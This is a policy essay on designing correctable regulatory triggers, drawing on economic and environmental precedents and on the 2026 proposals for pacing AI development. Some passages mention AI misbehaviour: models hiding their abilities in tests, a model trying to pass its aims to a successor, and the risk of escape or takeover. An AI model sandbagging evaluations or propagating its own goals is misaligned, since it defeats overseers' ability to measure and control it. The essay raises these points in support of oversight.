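In December 2012 the Federal Reserve replaced the date in its interest-rate guidance with a threshold. It expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, provided that it did not forecast inflation above 2.5 percent and that people's long-term expectations of inflation remained stable. The change did not reflect a new forecast, and 13 of the 19 policymakers still thought the first rise should come in 2015, according to projections published by the Federal Reserve. The threshold let the expected time of the first rise change with the economy, without a new announcement each time.

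The Bank of England adopted a similar threshold in August 2013. It would not consider raising its interest rate from 0.5 percent until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013) and the Bank's papers describe three "knockout" conditions, two about inflation and one about financial stability. The guidance would lapse early if any of them failed.

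The Bank did not expect unemployment to fall to 7 percent until 2016, but by the three months to November 2013 it was already down to 7.1 percent. In February 2014 the Bank forecast that unemployment would pass the threshold within weeks, and replaced the guidance after six months, according to The Independent's *Mark Carney switches forward guidance rules*. Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, said rates could stay low because the economy still had spare capacity.

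Neither unemployment threshold was a true policy trigger, because reaching it did not oblige the central bank to raise interest rates. The Washington Times (2012) reported that Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, described 6.5 percent as the point at which the Fed would consider a rise. The Bank of England insisted that its 7 percent figure was a threshold and not a trigger, as Economics Online's *Forward guidance* notes, and said in January 2014 that it saw no immediate need to raise rates even if unemployment reached that level.

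That weakness limited the damage from the mistaken forecast. If the Bank had promised to raise rates at 7 percent, it would have had to do so about two years earlier than planned, while it still thought the economy needed help. Instead it had to rewrite its guidance, with some embarrassment. It may also have lost some credibility, since people had less reason to trust its next statement about future rates.

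The Bank used unemployment as a stand-in for spare capacity, but unemployment fell much faster than spare capacity did. Compute thresholds for AI can fail in the same way.

### Medicare's automatic fee cuts

Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays doctors a set fee for each service but does not limit how many services they provide. *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (Hahn and Mulvey, 2012) explains that Congress worried that the fee schedule alone would not hold spending down. In 1997 Congress therefore adopted the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula that compared spending on doctors' services with a target linked to economic growth and reduced the next year's fees if spending exceeded the target.

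This effect trigger depended on a prediction that Congress would let the cuts happen, and Congress mostly did not. According to Relias Media's *Congress Repeals Sustainable Growth Rate*, Congress passed 17 temporary patches in about a decade, at a cost of $150 billion. That money went to doctors for their work, but the formula was supposed to save it.

One patch raised Medicare's fees for doctors by 0.5 percent for only three months from January 2014, and the next froze them for a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (2014). Whenever a patch expired, the cut was due to take effect again, and by the spring of 2015 it was 21 percent.

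Congress repealed the formula that April, 18 years after adopting it. The House had passed essentially the same bill in 2014, but the Senate never voted on it, according to Medical Economics' *How Congress finally killed SGR*. The new law fixed the yearly rise at 0.5 percent until 2019 and at zero for the next five years.

Part of the trouble was that the cuts applied to all doctors, so a doctor who ordered few tests would lose as much per service as one who ordered many. All doctors had a reason to lobby against the cuts, and their groups campaigned for repeal for more than a decade.

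Kydland and Prescott's argument about time inconsistency fits this case well. Congress wanted future spending to be lower, but whenever a cut came due it preferred to pay the doctors. Making the cut automatic didn't solve this, because Congress could vote to suspend its own rule. The threat of cuts may still have restrained payments somewhat, since both the last patches and the permanent replacement gave doctors very small rises. It is hard to know whether Congress would have been more generous without it.

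### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosols. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their consumption from 1986 levels by 1998. *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* and records of the meetings show that governments agreed in 1990 to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 moved that deadline to the start of 1996, two years before the original deadline for halving consumption.

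The governments could move this quickly because the treaty has a separate procedure for chemicals it already covers. The parties review scientific and technical assessments and then agree on an "adjustment", which binds every country without further approval. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to approve. The Council of the European Communities noted in its *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) on the results of the 1990 meeting that "only the amendment needs to be approved".

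The 1990 meeting used both procedures, which allows a direct comparison. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The amendment governments adopted there took effect on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). The difficulty of regulating new chemicals may explain part of the gap, but waiting for each country's approval adds time regardless of the subject.

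Even with the faster procedure, Liz Cook of Friends of the Earth complained that governments had chosen the 1992 dates to suit the chemical industry rather than the ozone layer, according to Chemical Week's *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters*. Developing countries also kept a ten-year grace period. Later agreements could not undo the damage from CFCs released while the dates were too lenient.

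### Which corrections were cheap?

The table compares the cases, with the Bank of England representing the two central banks because its forecast failed more clearly.

| Case | Forecast or trigger | What happened | Who corrected it, and how quickly | What was hard to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1990 | Electric cars to be 2 percent of sales from 1998 and 10 percent from 2003 | Batteries were not ready | The regulator in 1996, a year after the experts reported | Investment by firms that expected the rule to last |
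| Biofuel, 2007 | 500 million gallons in 2012 | Official estimate of 10.45 million | The EPA each year, then a court a year after the 2012 estimate | Refiners' planning for 2012 |
| Bank of England, 2013 | Consider a rate rise at 7 percent unemployment, expected in 2016 | 7.1 percent by late 2013 | The Bank, within six months | Perhaps some credibility |
| Medicare, 1997 | Fee cuts when spending exceeded a target | Congress passed 17 patches | Congress, by repeal after 18 years | $150 billion of intended savings |
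| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Halve CFCs by 1998 | Governments decided that this was too little, too late | The parties, within three years | Damage from CFCs already released |

Mistakes were corrected fastest where somebody could change the number without passing a new law. California's regulator, the EPA, the Bank of England and the parties to the Montreal Protocol all had this power. Only Congress could change Medicare's formula, and replacing the formula took far longer than suspending it again. The EU's AI Act likewise allows its compute threshold to be changed without a new law, but not the dates when its high-risk rules take effect.

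Regular reviews also helped. California's board had to review its mandate every two years, the EPA had to make a new estimate every year, and the Montreal Protocol required periodic assessments. These reviews let officials admit that a number was wrong without first winning a political fight over whether to reopen the rule. But in California, they also gave the mandate's opponents a scheduled time to attack it.

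The size of the required response mattered too. A central bank that only has to reconsider its policy can tolerate a bad forecast, and a carmaker that can pay $5,000 a car knows the most it can lose. Congress would not allow an automatic cut of 21 percent in every doctor's fees because it was so severe. A smaller cut might have saved more money if Congress had let it take effect.

California's record shows the drawback of flexibility most clearly. The board avoided forcing companies to sell cars few people wanted, but firms that had prepared for the original dates lost money, and those that doubted the board would keep them did better. Resources for the Future's *California's Evolving Zero Emission Vehicle Program* proposes letting carmakers buy credits from the state at a fixed price, so that the board would not have to lower its targets whenever costs turned out high. The $5,000 fine in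 the 1990 rule should have worked in much the same way, yet the board still backed down. Perhaps companies that would buy a credit would not pay a fine, because they do not want a reputation for breaking the law.

Across these cases, governments more often failed to enforce a rule than became locked into a costly mistake. California repeatedly weakened its mandate, and Congress kept suspending its Medicare formula. The large cut in the biofuel quota was different because the law had provided for it. No government in the five cases spent years enforcing an expensive target after recognising that the forecast was wrong. Medicare came closest to lock-in, since Congress was stuck for years with a formula that it would neither apply nor remove.

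Five hand-picked cases cannot show how often either failure happens. People study these rules partly because they failed conspicuously or, in the case of the Montreal Protocol, succeeded unusually well. A rule that imposed a moderate, unnecessary cost for 30 years might attract little attention, so a list of famous cases probably makes lock-in look rarer than it is.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

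Officials may have much less time to make corrections with AI. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow fourfold in the eight months that the Montreal adjustments took to come into force, and nearly threefold in the Bank of England's six months. The Montreal procedure, though fast for chemicals, might therefore be slow for AI. Reviews every two years, as in California, would be much too rare unless officials could also act between them.

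Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. California's first requirements likewise applied to just seven carmakers, and the board could negotiate the 1996 agreements with them directly. But a regulator that deals with a few firms also depends on them for information. California's worst forecast came from one company's announcement about its own product, and AI developers know far more about their unreleased models than any government does. With so few firms, one that refuses to cooperate can also defeat much of a rule's purpose.

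A more serious difference is that AI capabilities are harder to measure. Officials could count electric cars, gallons of fuel and tons of CFCs, so people argued about the forecasts but seldom about whether a company or country had met its target. Testing whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon doesn't produce a count like that. The Bank of England's experience suggests that even an undisputed number can mislead, and the test result behind a capability trigger could be both disputed and misleading.

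California and Congress were also waiting for useful technologies that arrived late, whereas a capability trigger responds to a dangerous ability that may arrive early. The safeguards required by an AI law are a closer parallel. Requiring AI companies to protect their models against state-backed hackers before anyone knew how would be like requiring electric cars before the batteries existed. The requirement might speed up the research, as California's mandate probably did, but officials would be under pressure to relax it if the safeguard was late. If they did and someone stole a dangerous model, the government could not get it back, whereas California could still clean up its traffic after relaxing its rule.

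## How can a trigger be designed so that it can be corrected?

Officials corrected the biofuel quota and the ozone treaty fairly quickly because the rules already gave someone the power to change the numbers. Specialists in planning under uncertainty have developed this idea into a method called adaptive policy, which Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave described in *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001). Policymakers choose a basic policy and list the assumptions it depends on. For each assumption that might fail, they pick a signpost (a quantity to watch) and a trigger (the value at which they will respond). If a signpost reaches its trigger, they may adjust the policy or, if its main assumptions have failed, start again.

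For a law with a compute threshold, one signpost could be the amount of compute needed to reach a given test score. If that amount fell tenfold, the regulator would lower the threshold. If training compute stopped predicting capability, changing the threshold would not help, and the legislature would have to replace the measure.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues added the order of decisions in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Each measure has a tipping point, a condition such as a certain rise in sea level, beyond which it no longer works. Planners map the measures they could switch to at each tipping point and use scenarios only to estimate when it will arrive. If the sea rises faster than expected, the dates change but the map stays the same. The map also shows which early choices would rule out later ones.

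The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, applies similar reasoning to London's flood defences. The agency monitors sea level and other indicators and reviews the plan regularly. Because large defences take decades to build, it must decide on them well before the water reaches the limit of the old ones. Suppose a new barrier takes 30 years to build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the agency must decide by the time the water is 15 centimetres below the limit. If it rises 10 millimetres a year, the agency must decide by the time it is 30 centimetres below. In 2023 the agency brought forward the raising of some defences by 15 years, to 2050. It also plans to decide by 2040 what to do about the Thames Barrier, so that the work can be finished by 2070.

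### The forecast inside a capability trigger

AI capabilities grow more like compound interest than like the sea, so the safety margin is a ratio instead of a height. Suppose capability doubles every D months and the response lag is R months. Then R months before AI reaches the dangerous level, it is R/D doublings below it, so

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−R/D).

If the safeguard takes 12 months, the trigger should be at about a third of the dangerous level when capability doubles every seven months, and at an eighth when it doubles every four. At an 89-day doubling time, the fastest of METR's estimates, it should be at about a seventeenth. Setting the trigger this way requires a prediction of the doubling time (D) and of how long the safeguard will take (R), but not of the year in which the danger will arrive.

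Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 167 hours, or a month's work. The three triggers would then be at about 51, 21 and 10 hours. Claude Mythos Preview already had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, so the 10-hour trigger, which assumes the fastest rate, should have fired by then. Nobody could tell whether the other two should have fired, because 16 hours is only a lower bound.

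If the legislature assumes the wrong doubling time (D), the warning it receives is R × (actual D ÷ assumed D), where R is the time needed to prepare the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard takes 12 months. If the legislature assumes a doubling time of seven months and the true figure is four, it gets about seven months' warning and the safeguard is about five months late. If it assumes four months and the true figure is seven, it gets 21 months' warning and the safeguard is ready nine months early.

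| Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard takes 12 months | 30% | 13% | 6% |
| Safeguard takes 6 months | 55% | 35% | 24% |
| Safeguard takes 3 months | 74% | 59% | 49% |

An earlier trigger leaves more time for progress to stall before the danger arrives. Suppose progress has a 10 percent chance of stalling before each doubling. With a 12-month safeguard, about 17 percent of alarms would prove false with a seven-month doubling time, 27 percent with a four-month doubling time and 35 percent with an 89-day doubling time. If the risk of a stall depended on time instead, faster progress would not raise this share. But testers would still have to judge the danger from models much less capable than the dangerous ones, which makes mistakes more likely.

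Shortening R helps at every rate of progress and makes the forecast matter less. The triggers for the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of five with a 12-month safeguard, but by a factor of only 1.5 with a three-month one. R covers every delay after a model reaches the trigger level, including the wait for the next test and any argument about the result. Testing every six months can therefore add up to six months to R before work on the safeguard starts.

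### Ways to revise a rule

A legislature can let a regulator change a threshold, as the EU does for its compute threshold, or replace the measure. But the regulator may change course for political reasons. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives the example of the American council that decides which financial firms need stricter supervision. The council tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed undoing part of the change in 2026.

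A regulator may also fail to use its power, which scheduled reviews can help prevent. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests reviews every three or six months for public bodies that use AI. If capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews but only about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. Mehta would require at least one review a year and add an emergency procedure for new kinds of danger. Officials can still hold a review and change nothing, so the law could lower the threshold automatically unless the regulator publishes reasons for keeping it.

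An expiry clause ends a rule unless legislators renew it, so a mistaken rule can't survive through inertia alone. California included a small one in a law on AI layoffs passed in September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026), a state agency must report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 2028, and that duty expires a year later. But a deadlocked legislature lets good rules lapse along with bad ones. Three years is nine doublings at the four-month rate, so a safeguard could expire just as it became necessary. Expiry suits burdensome restrictions better than inexpensive monitoring, which does little harm if it continues too long.

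Legislators can also add a deadline to a condition, as the European Commission proposed for its duties on high-risk AI systems. The safeguard is then required when a test finds the capability or when the deadline arrives, whichever comes first. This protects against tests that miss the danger and officials who delay declaring that the condition is met. But setting the deadline also requires a forecast. A deadline that is too late gives no protection, and one that is too early makes the condition irrelevant. Deadlines work best for safeguards that cost little to adopt unnecessarily.

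Responses can also grow in steps, for example from more frequent testing to tighter security and then to limits on release. Each error then has smaller consequences, and a developer gains less by keeping a model just below a threshold. Steps work less well when progress is rapid. If the steps are one doubling apart and capability doubles every four months, a safeguard that takes a year to build will be three steps behind when it is ready.

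A trigger needs a separate rule for ending the safeguard it starts. Unemployment benefits that start when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent could continue until the rate had stayed below 7.5 percent for several months, so that small changes wouldn't switch them on and off. A capability trigger can't work this way, because a model won't lose a dangerous ability the way an economy recovers from high unemployment. Ending the safeguard requires other evidence, such as a better test showing that the alarm was false, or proof that defenders have fixed the weakness the model could exploit. The developer has the most to gain from producing this evidence, so someone else should check it.

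Finally, governments can shorten R directly by taking steps that are useful whatever happens, such as hiring testers or giving an agency the legal power to act. These steps can still prepare a country for the wrong event. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

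### Planning around what a government can do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* proposes a way to avoid that mistake, using methods from defence planning and Dutch flood policy. The capabilities in its title are government powers, such as the power to cut off a dangerous model's computing supply, not the abilities of AI systems. Planners collect a wide range of possible crises, ask which powers each would require, and check whether the government could use them in time. They repeat the exercise whenever conditions reach agreed signposts.

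The researchers considered four dangers: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the concentration of power. For each danger, they looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. This is meant to keep planners from filling the list with whatever currently worries them. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, once derived its list of necessary powers from 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.

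In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 government powers. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only actions capable of stopping a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32 percent. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 powers, with no substitutes, so lacking any one of the 12 could defeat the whole response.

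At most two raters judged each power, and the researchers don't put much weight on the rankings. Their more useful finding is that governments could rarely use these powers in time without preparing first. This matters for response lag because a trigger that requires a shutdown achieves little if no agency knows how to carry one out. Britain's national risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, so Britain would start late on a safeguard that takes three years to build, even if the assessment worked perfectly.

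### Thresholds that tighten when progress speeds up

After the 2008 financial crisis, the international rules known as Basel III made banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Regulators can raise the requirement during a credit boom and lower it afterwards. Mehta proposes something similar for the AI systems that developers use internally. Riskier systems would face more audits, stronger isolation, and limits on which tools they can use and how quickly they can be deployed. These requirements would tighten when progress accelerated across the industry.

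One of Mehta's measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

exposure = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, scores 4 × 10^25. If its developer isolates it so that its reach falls to 0.05, its score falls to a tenth of that. Mehta sets a minimum reach for highly capable models so that isolating them never makes them look harmless.

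Another measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. With Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours of ordinary use by independent testers count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 300. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

The regulator would detect a surge using an index of how quickly exposure was growing across the leading companies, test scores, and any crossings of danger thresholds. It would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide not to tighten the rules. Bank regulators treat the ratio of credit to national income in much the same way. This approach seems a sensible compromise between automatic triggers and full discretion, because a regulator that didn't act on a surge would at least have to defend its decision.

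The lead-time formula supports tightening, since a trigger has to be set further below the dangerous level as D falls. It gives less support to Mehta's proposal to relax the requirements when progress slows. A slowdown justifies moving the warning level closer to the dangerous level, but a model that has already passed that level needs the same protection as before. Part of Mehta's argument for relaxing the requirements is that rules which demonstrably loosen are more likely to survive a change of government.

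The relative scales are also a weakness. If a new system is twice as autonomous as any earlier one, an existing model's autonomy score falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which halves its exposure even though the model hasn't changed. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same flaw.

Companies would also try to improve their scores without reducing the risk. Banks did this by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models, so regulators set a floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets now count as at least 72.5% of the figure the standard method gives. Mehta would likewise use standard tables to judge autonomy and reach, and let outsiders audit the results.

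Mehta concedes that the comparison with banking has limits. Accountants can't audit AI capability the way they audit a balance sheet, and no market continuously prices the risk of a developer's models. If the safeguards fail, AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend money in a panic. Nobody has tried the scheme yet, and Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot.

### Different evidence for different policies

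Sarma and colleagues would tie security policy to demonstrated capabilities and jobs policy to observed effects. They reason that a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Evaluators would therefore need access to models before release, and would also have to consider how hard the ability is to use in practice. Support for research and computing infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts, because these programmes take years and are expensive to stop and restart.

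This division is useful, though the researchers admit that one development can belong to several categories. For example, a model that automates software engineering may threaten both network security and programmers' jobs. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s, and recommend watching several indicators in real time. They argue their case without testing such policies. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

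Xavier's framework for public bodies automatically imposes stricter access controls, independent review or suspension when certain capabilities or incidents appear, whereas Sarma and colleagues would use such signs only to prompt a reassessment. The choice between these approaches could depend on the consequences of a false alarm. An unnecessary access control is easy to remove, so it can start automatically, while an expensive suspension is better decided through a reassessment with a short deadline.

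### Triggers for job losses

Several proposals for effect triggers concern employment. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators pass several sets of rules now and let events determine which take effect. If jobs disappeared, unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich would rise. If jobs grew, workers would get better sick leave and companies would get fewer subsidies. *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, a shorter version of the argument in the Financial Times, notes that American states already have conditional laws on Medicaid and rent control. Courts would settle disputes over whether a condition had been met, which could add months to the response lag.

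Skladany expects such laws to give companies stability and leave legislators free to change them at any time. These benefits conflict, because a company can't rely on a schedule that the legislature keeps changing.

Anthropic (2026) gives more detail in its *Economic Policy Framework*, which uses unemployment as the main trigger. At around 5 percent, it proposes investment accounts and insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. The accounts have to start before any disruption because they need time to grow. At around 10 percent, it would have unemployment benefits extended automatically and would support regulating how fast companies displace workers. Above "historical peaks", it would consider new taxes and lasting income support, though it isn't ready to recommend specific policies. That last trigger is vague because it could refer to the American peak of about 15 percent in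 2020 or the one of about 25 percent in 1933.

Even an undisputed unemployment rate can understate job losses. Suppose 95 of the 100 people in a labour force have jobs, and five of them lose theirs. If all five look for work, unemployment rises from 5 to 10 percent. If they stop looking, statisticians no longer count them in the labour force, and the rate rises only to 5 out of 95, or 5.3 percent. The job losses would reach Anthropic's second tier only in the first case. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch participation, wages and underemployment as well.

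Ending the support raises a similar problem. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which governments should withdraw the extra help, from a lasting fall in the demand for human labour. The unemployment rate could look the same in both cases early on. Some measures that help during a temporary shock could do harm if the fall is lasting, by tying people's incomes more closely to jobs that are disappearing.

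OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds", but gives no figures for those thresholds. If a threshold counts only job losses due to AI, someone must work out which losses AI caused. Researchers cited in the Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* would avoid this by expanding programmes for all unemployed workers, not just those who can prove they lost their jobs to AI.

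This works for benefits, because someone who loses a job in an ordinary recession needs the money too. It works less well for the tax on AI companies that CBS News described, which rises with general unemployment. A banking crisis would raise that tax even if AI had eliminated no jobs. A fair version of the tax requires evidence of what caused the unemployment.

California's new law will supply some of this evidence. From January 2027, employers that give notice of mass layoffs must say how many are substantially due to AI or other automation, and the state will publish quarterly totals. But the notice rules apply only when at least 50 people lose their jobs at a site that has employed 75 or more. They also don't cover jobs that employers never fill, which New York's bill would count, according to the National Law Review. If these reports determined a company's taxes, the company would have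 a reason to attribute its layoffs to other causes.

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht doubts that conditional laws work at all. He argues that a condition will be either too vague, such as the verdict of an expert panel, or so specific that developers can manipulate it, for example by making a model hide its abilities in tests. Manipulation is a serious problem for capability triggers, but less so for unemployment triggers, because no single developer can easily manipulate unemployment. But Leicht also points out that a small improvement in AI could cause a sudden change in its effects, and economic statistics would then arrive too late. Governments can backdate payments to make up for lost wages, but this doesn't undo the harm to people who lost their homes while waiting.

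He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years. OpenAI's proposals face a related problem. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged many of them politically viable only after severe disruption, when it would be too late to prepare. Combining a trigger with immediate improvements could help. Anthropic notes that many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Replacing these systems would give politicians something to show voters now and would prevent late payments when a trigger takes effect on time.

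### Does easy revision weaken the commitment?

A developer that expects to persuade the regulator to waive a threshold has less reason to prepare for it. In the earlier example of a government that enforces a stop, preparing meant a loss of 2 and allowed a short stop with a further loss of 1, while an unprepared developer faced a long stop with a loss of 15. Suppose the developer bears all these losses, and the regulator will waive the stop with probability w. The average loss is then 2 + (1 − w) with preparation and 15(1 − w) without it. Preparing gives the smaller average loss as long as w is below 6/7, or about 86 percent, so a rule can be quite flexible and still give the developer reason to prepare.

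But this assumes that preparation doesn't affect the chance of a waiver. If companies put off preparing because they expect a postponement like the EU's, their unreadiness may make a waiver almost certain. A regulator can reduce this risk by announcing that it will not accept a company's lack of preparation as a reason for delay.

Mehta suggests several protections against industry influence, including a waiting period before officials can join the companies they regulate, publication of private meetings, and enough technical staff to check companies' claims. The regulator can also misuse a flexible rule, for example by punishing a company that is out of political favour. Mehta would therefore let courts review the regulator's most important decisions and limit what it can do with the data it collects.

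The law can also make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The pressure to raise a threshold is greatest when a valuable model is about to cross it. The law could require several months' notice before any relaxation took effect, and exclude models already under review. A developer would then gain less by lobbying as its model neared the threshold. The regulator could still tighten the rule immediately on new evidence. Like Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, such a law would set the procedure for changing the threshold while leaving the number adjustable.

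The drawback is that false alarms last longer. A few extra months of filtering dangerous requests may be tolerable, but a few extra months of halted development could do far more harm than the original mistake. For a halt, a short expiry date may be the better default, with the regulator having to produce new evidence for each extension.

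## Should a law that slows AI development be keyed to capabilities, waiting periods or compute?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" AI research that AI systems carry out themselves, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. By December, legislators could choose among laws that would block models that reach a certain level of capability, make companies wait before using a new model to build the next one, or, from a fixed date, limit the computing power companies spend on research. The decision will probably fall to the Congress that meets in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*).

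### Amodei's outline

The best-known outline is in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first and its benefits will be great. But he wants companies to slow down enough to proceed safely.

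His outline has five parts. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they sold it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The government could block models that passed set capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Common Dreams notes that the outline is more detailed and has more explicit limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

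Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states could go further than the federal law in most areas. Obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz supports both points but doubts that the audits would achieve much, since a company could probably game a risk report. He adds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

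Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. It postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the weights and make the models more reliably do what their developers intend. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using that model in research on improving later ones.

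Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. The delay is probably real, though, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

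The six-week waiting period may have little effect, because research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the delay.

### Capability thresholds

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site. He suggests no specific thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them. The agency would have to decide how capable a model must be to count as dangerous and how much improvement in safety is enough.

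AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, gives two good reasons for regulating risk directly instead of compute. First, a cap that holds research to a constant share of compute gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, when extra time is least valuable. Second, a company that catches a model trying to pass its aims on to its successor should withdraw that model, but a compute cap would not require it to. A company that must show its work is safe has a reason to withdraw the model, and to choose safer designs even when they cost more.

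In August the group thought that a system of this kind would be ideal if run well, but that running it well would be difficult. By November it opposed relying on such a system for now. Westover (2026) explains why in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A safety case is an argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Under the system he criticises, a company that wants to deploy a model must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

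Westover then imagines a magic box that can tell whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. He thinks blocking only the releases it flagged as dangerous would still be a mistake, because a hostile state could steal a company's methods or unreleased model and use them without safeguards. A late halt at an unpredictable moment would also leave governments little time to reach an agreement with other countries. Slowing down now would be more credible than a promise to stop later.

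Amodei's outline partly answers this objection because it would let the government block training and internal use as well as release. An agency could also set its threshold well below the dangerous level, as the lead-time formula requires when progress is fast. But it would then have to halt models that nobody could show to be dangerous, and companies would contest its decisions.

Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them to approve models, so he expects them to give dangerous models official approval. They might also favour some companies over others, or halt development for so long that an adversary built powerful AI first.

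Auditors would have to detect small differences in risk. For illustration, AI Futures Project supposed that limits on risk could reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent, the figure Gan also used, to about 40 percent without letting China overtake. Three leading companies could then each run a risk of roughly 1 percent a month for 17 months before their combined risk reached 40 percent, since 0.99^51 is about 0.6. An auditor would have to distinguish a company with a monthly risk of 1 percent from one with a risk of 2 percent, which would use up the same allowance in half the time. METR's existing report on the companies' risks gives no quantitative estimates.

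A few weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, Constantin reports. But according to Diario TI, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of this speedup for commercial reasons. A regulator could demand to see such evidence, but the public would still have to trust the regulator's reading of it.

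A common measure of capability would help. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies can calculate perplexity easily, but it is only an indirect sign of whether a model can break into a network or evade its developers.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable, but it could use the model for safety work. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

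This rule does not require a forecast of when that might become possible, because the delay grows with how much a new model speeds up research. Suppose the next model requires 12 units of research, and a company's existing AI lets it do 2 units a month. If the new model raises this to 3 units, the company needs four months without a waiting period and five months with a three-month wait. If the new model raises it to 6 units, the company needs two months without the wait and four with it. If the new model doesn't speed up research, the wait causes no delay. As AI Futures Project points out, people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept such a rule, because it would have little effect if they were right.

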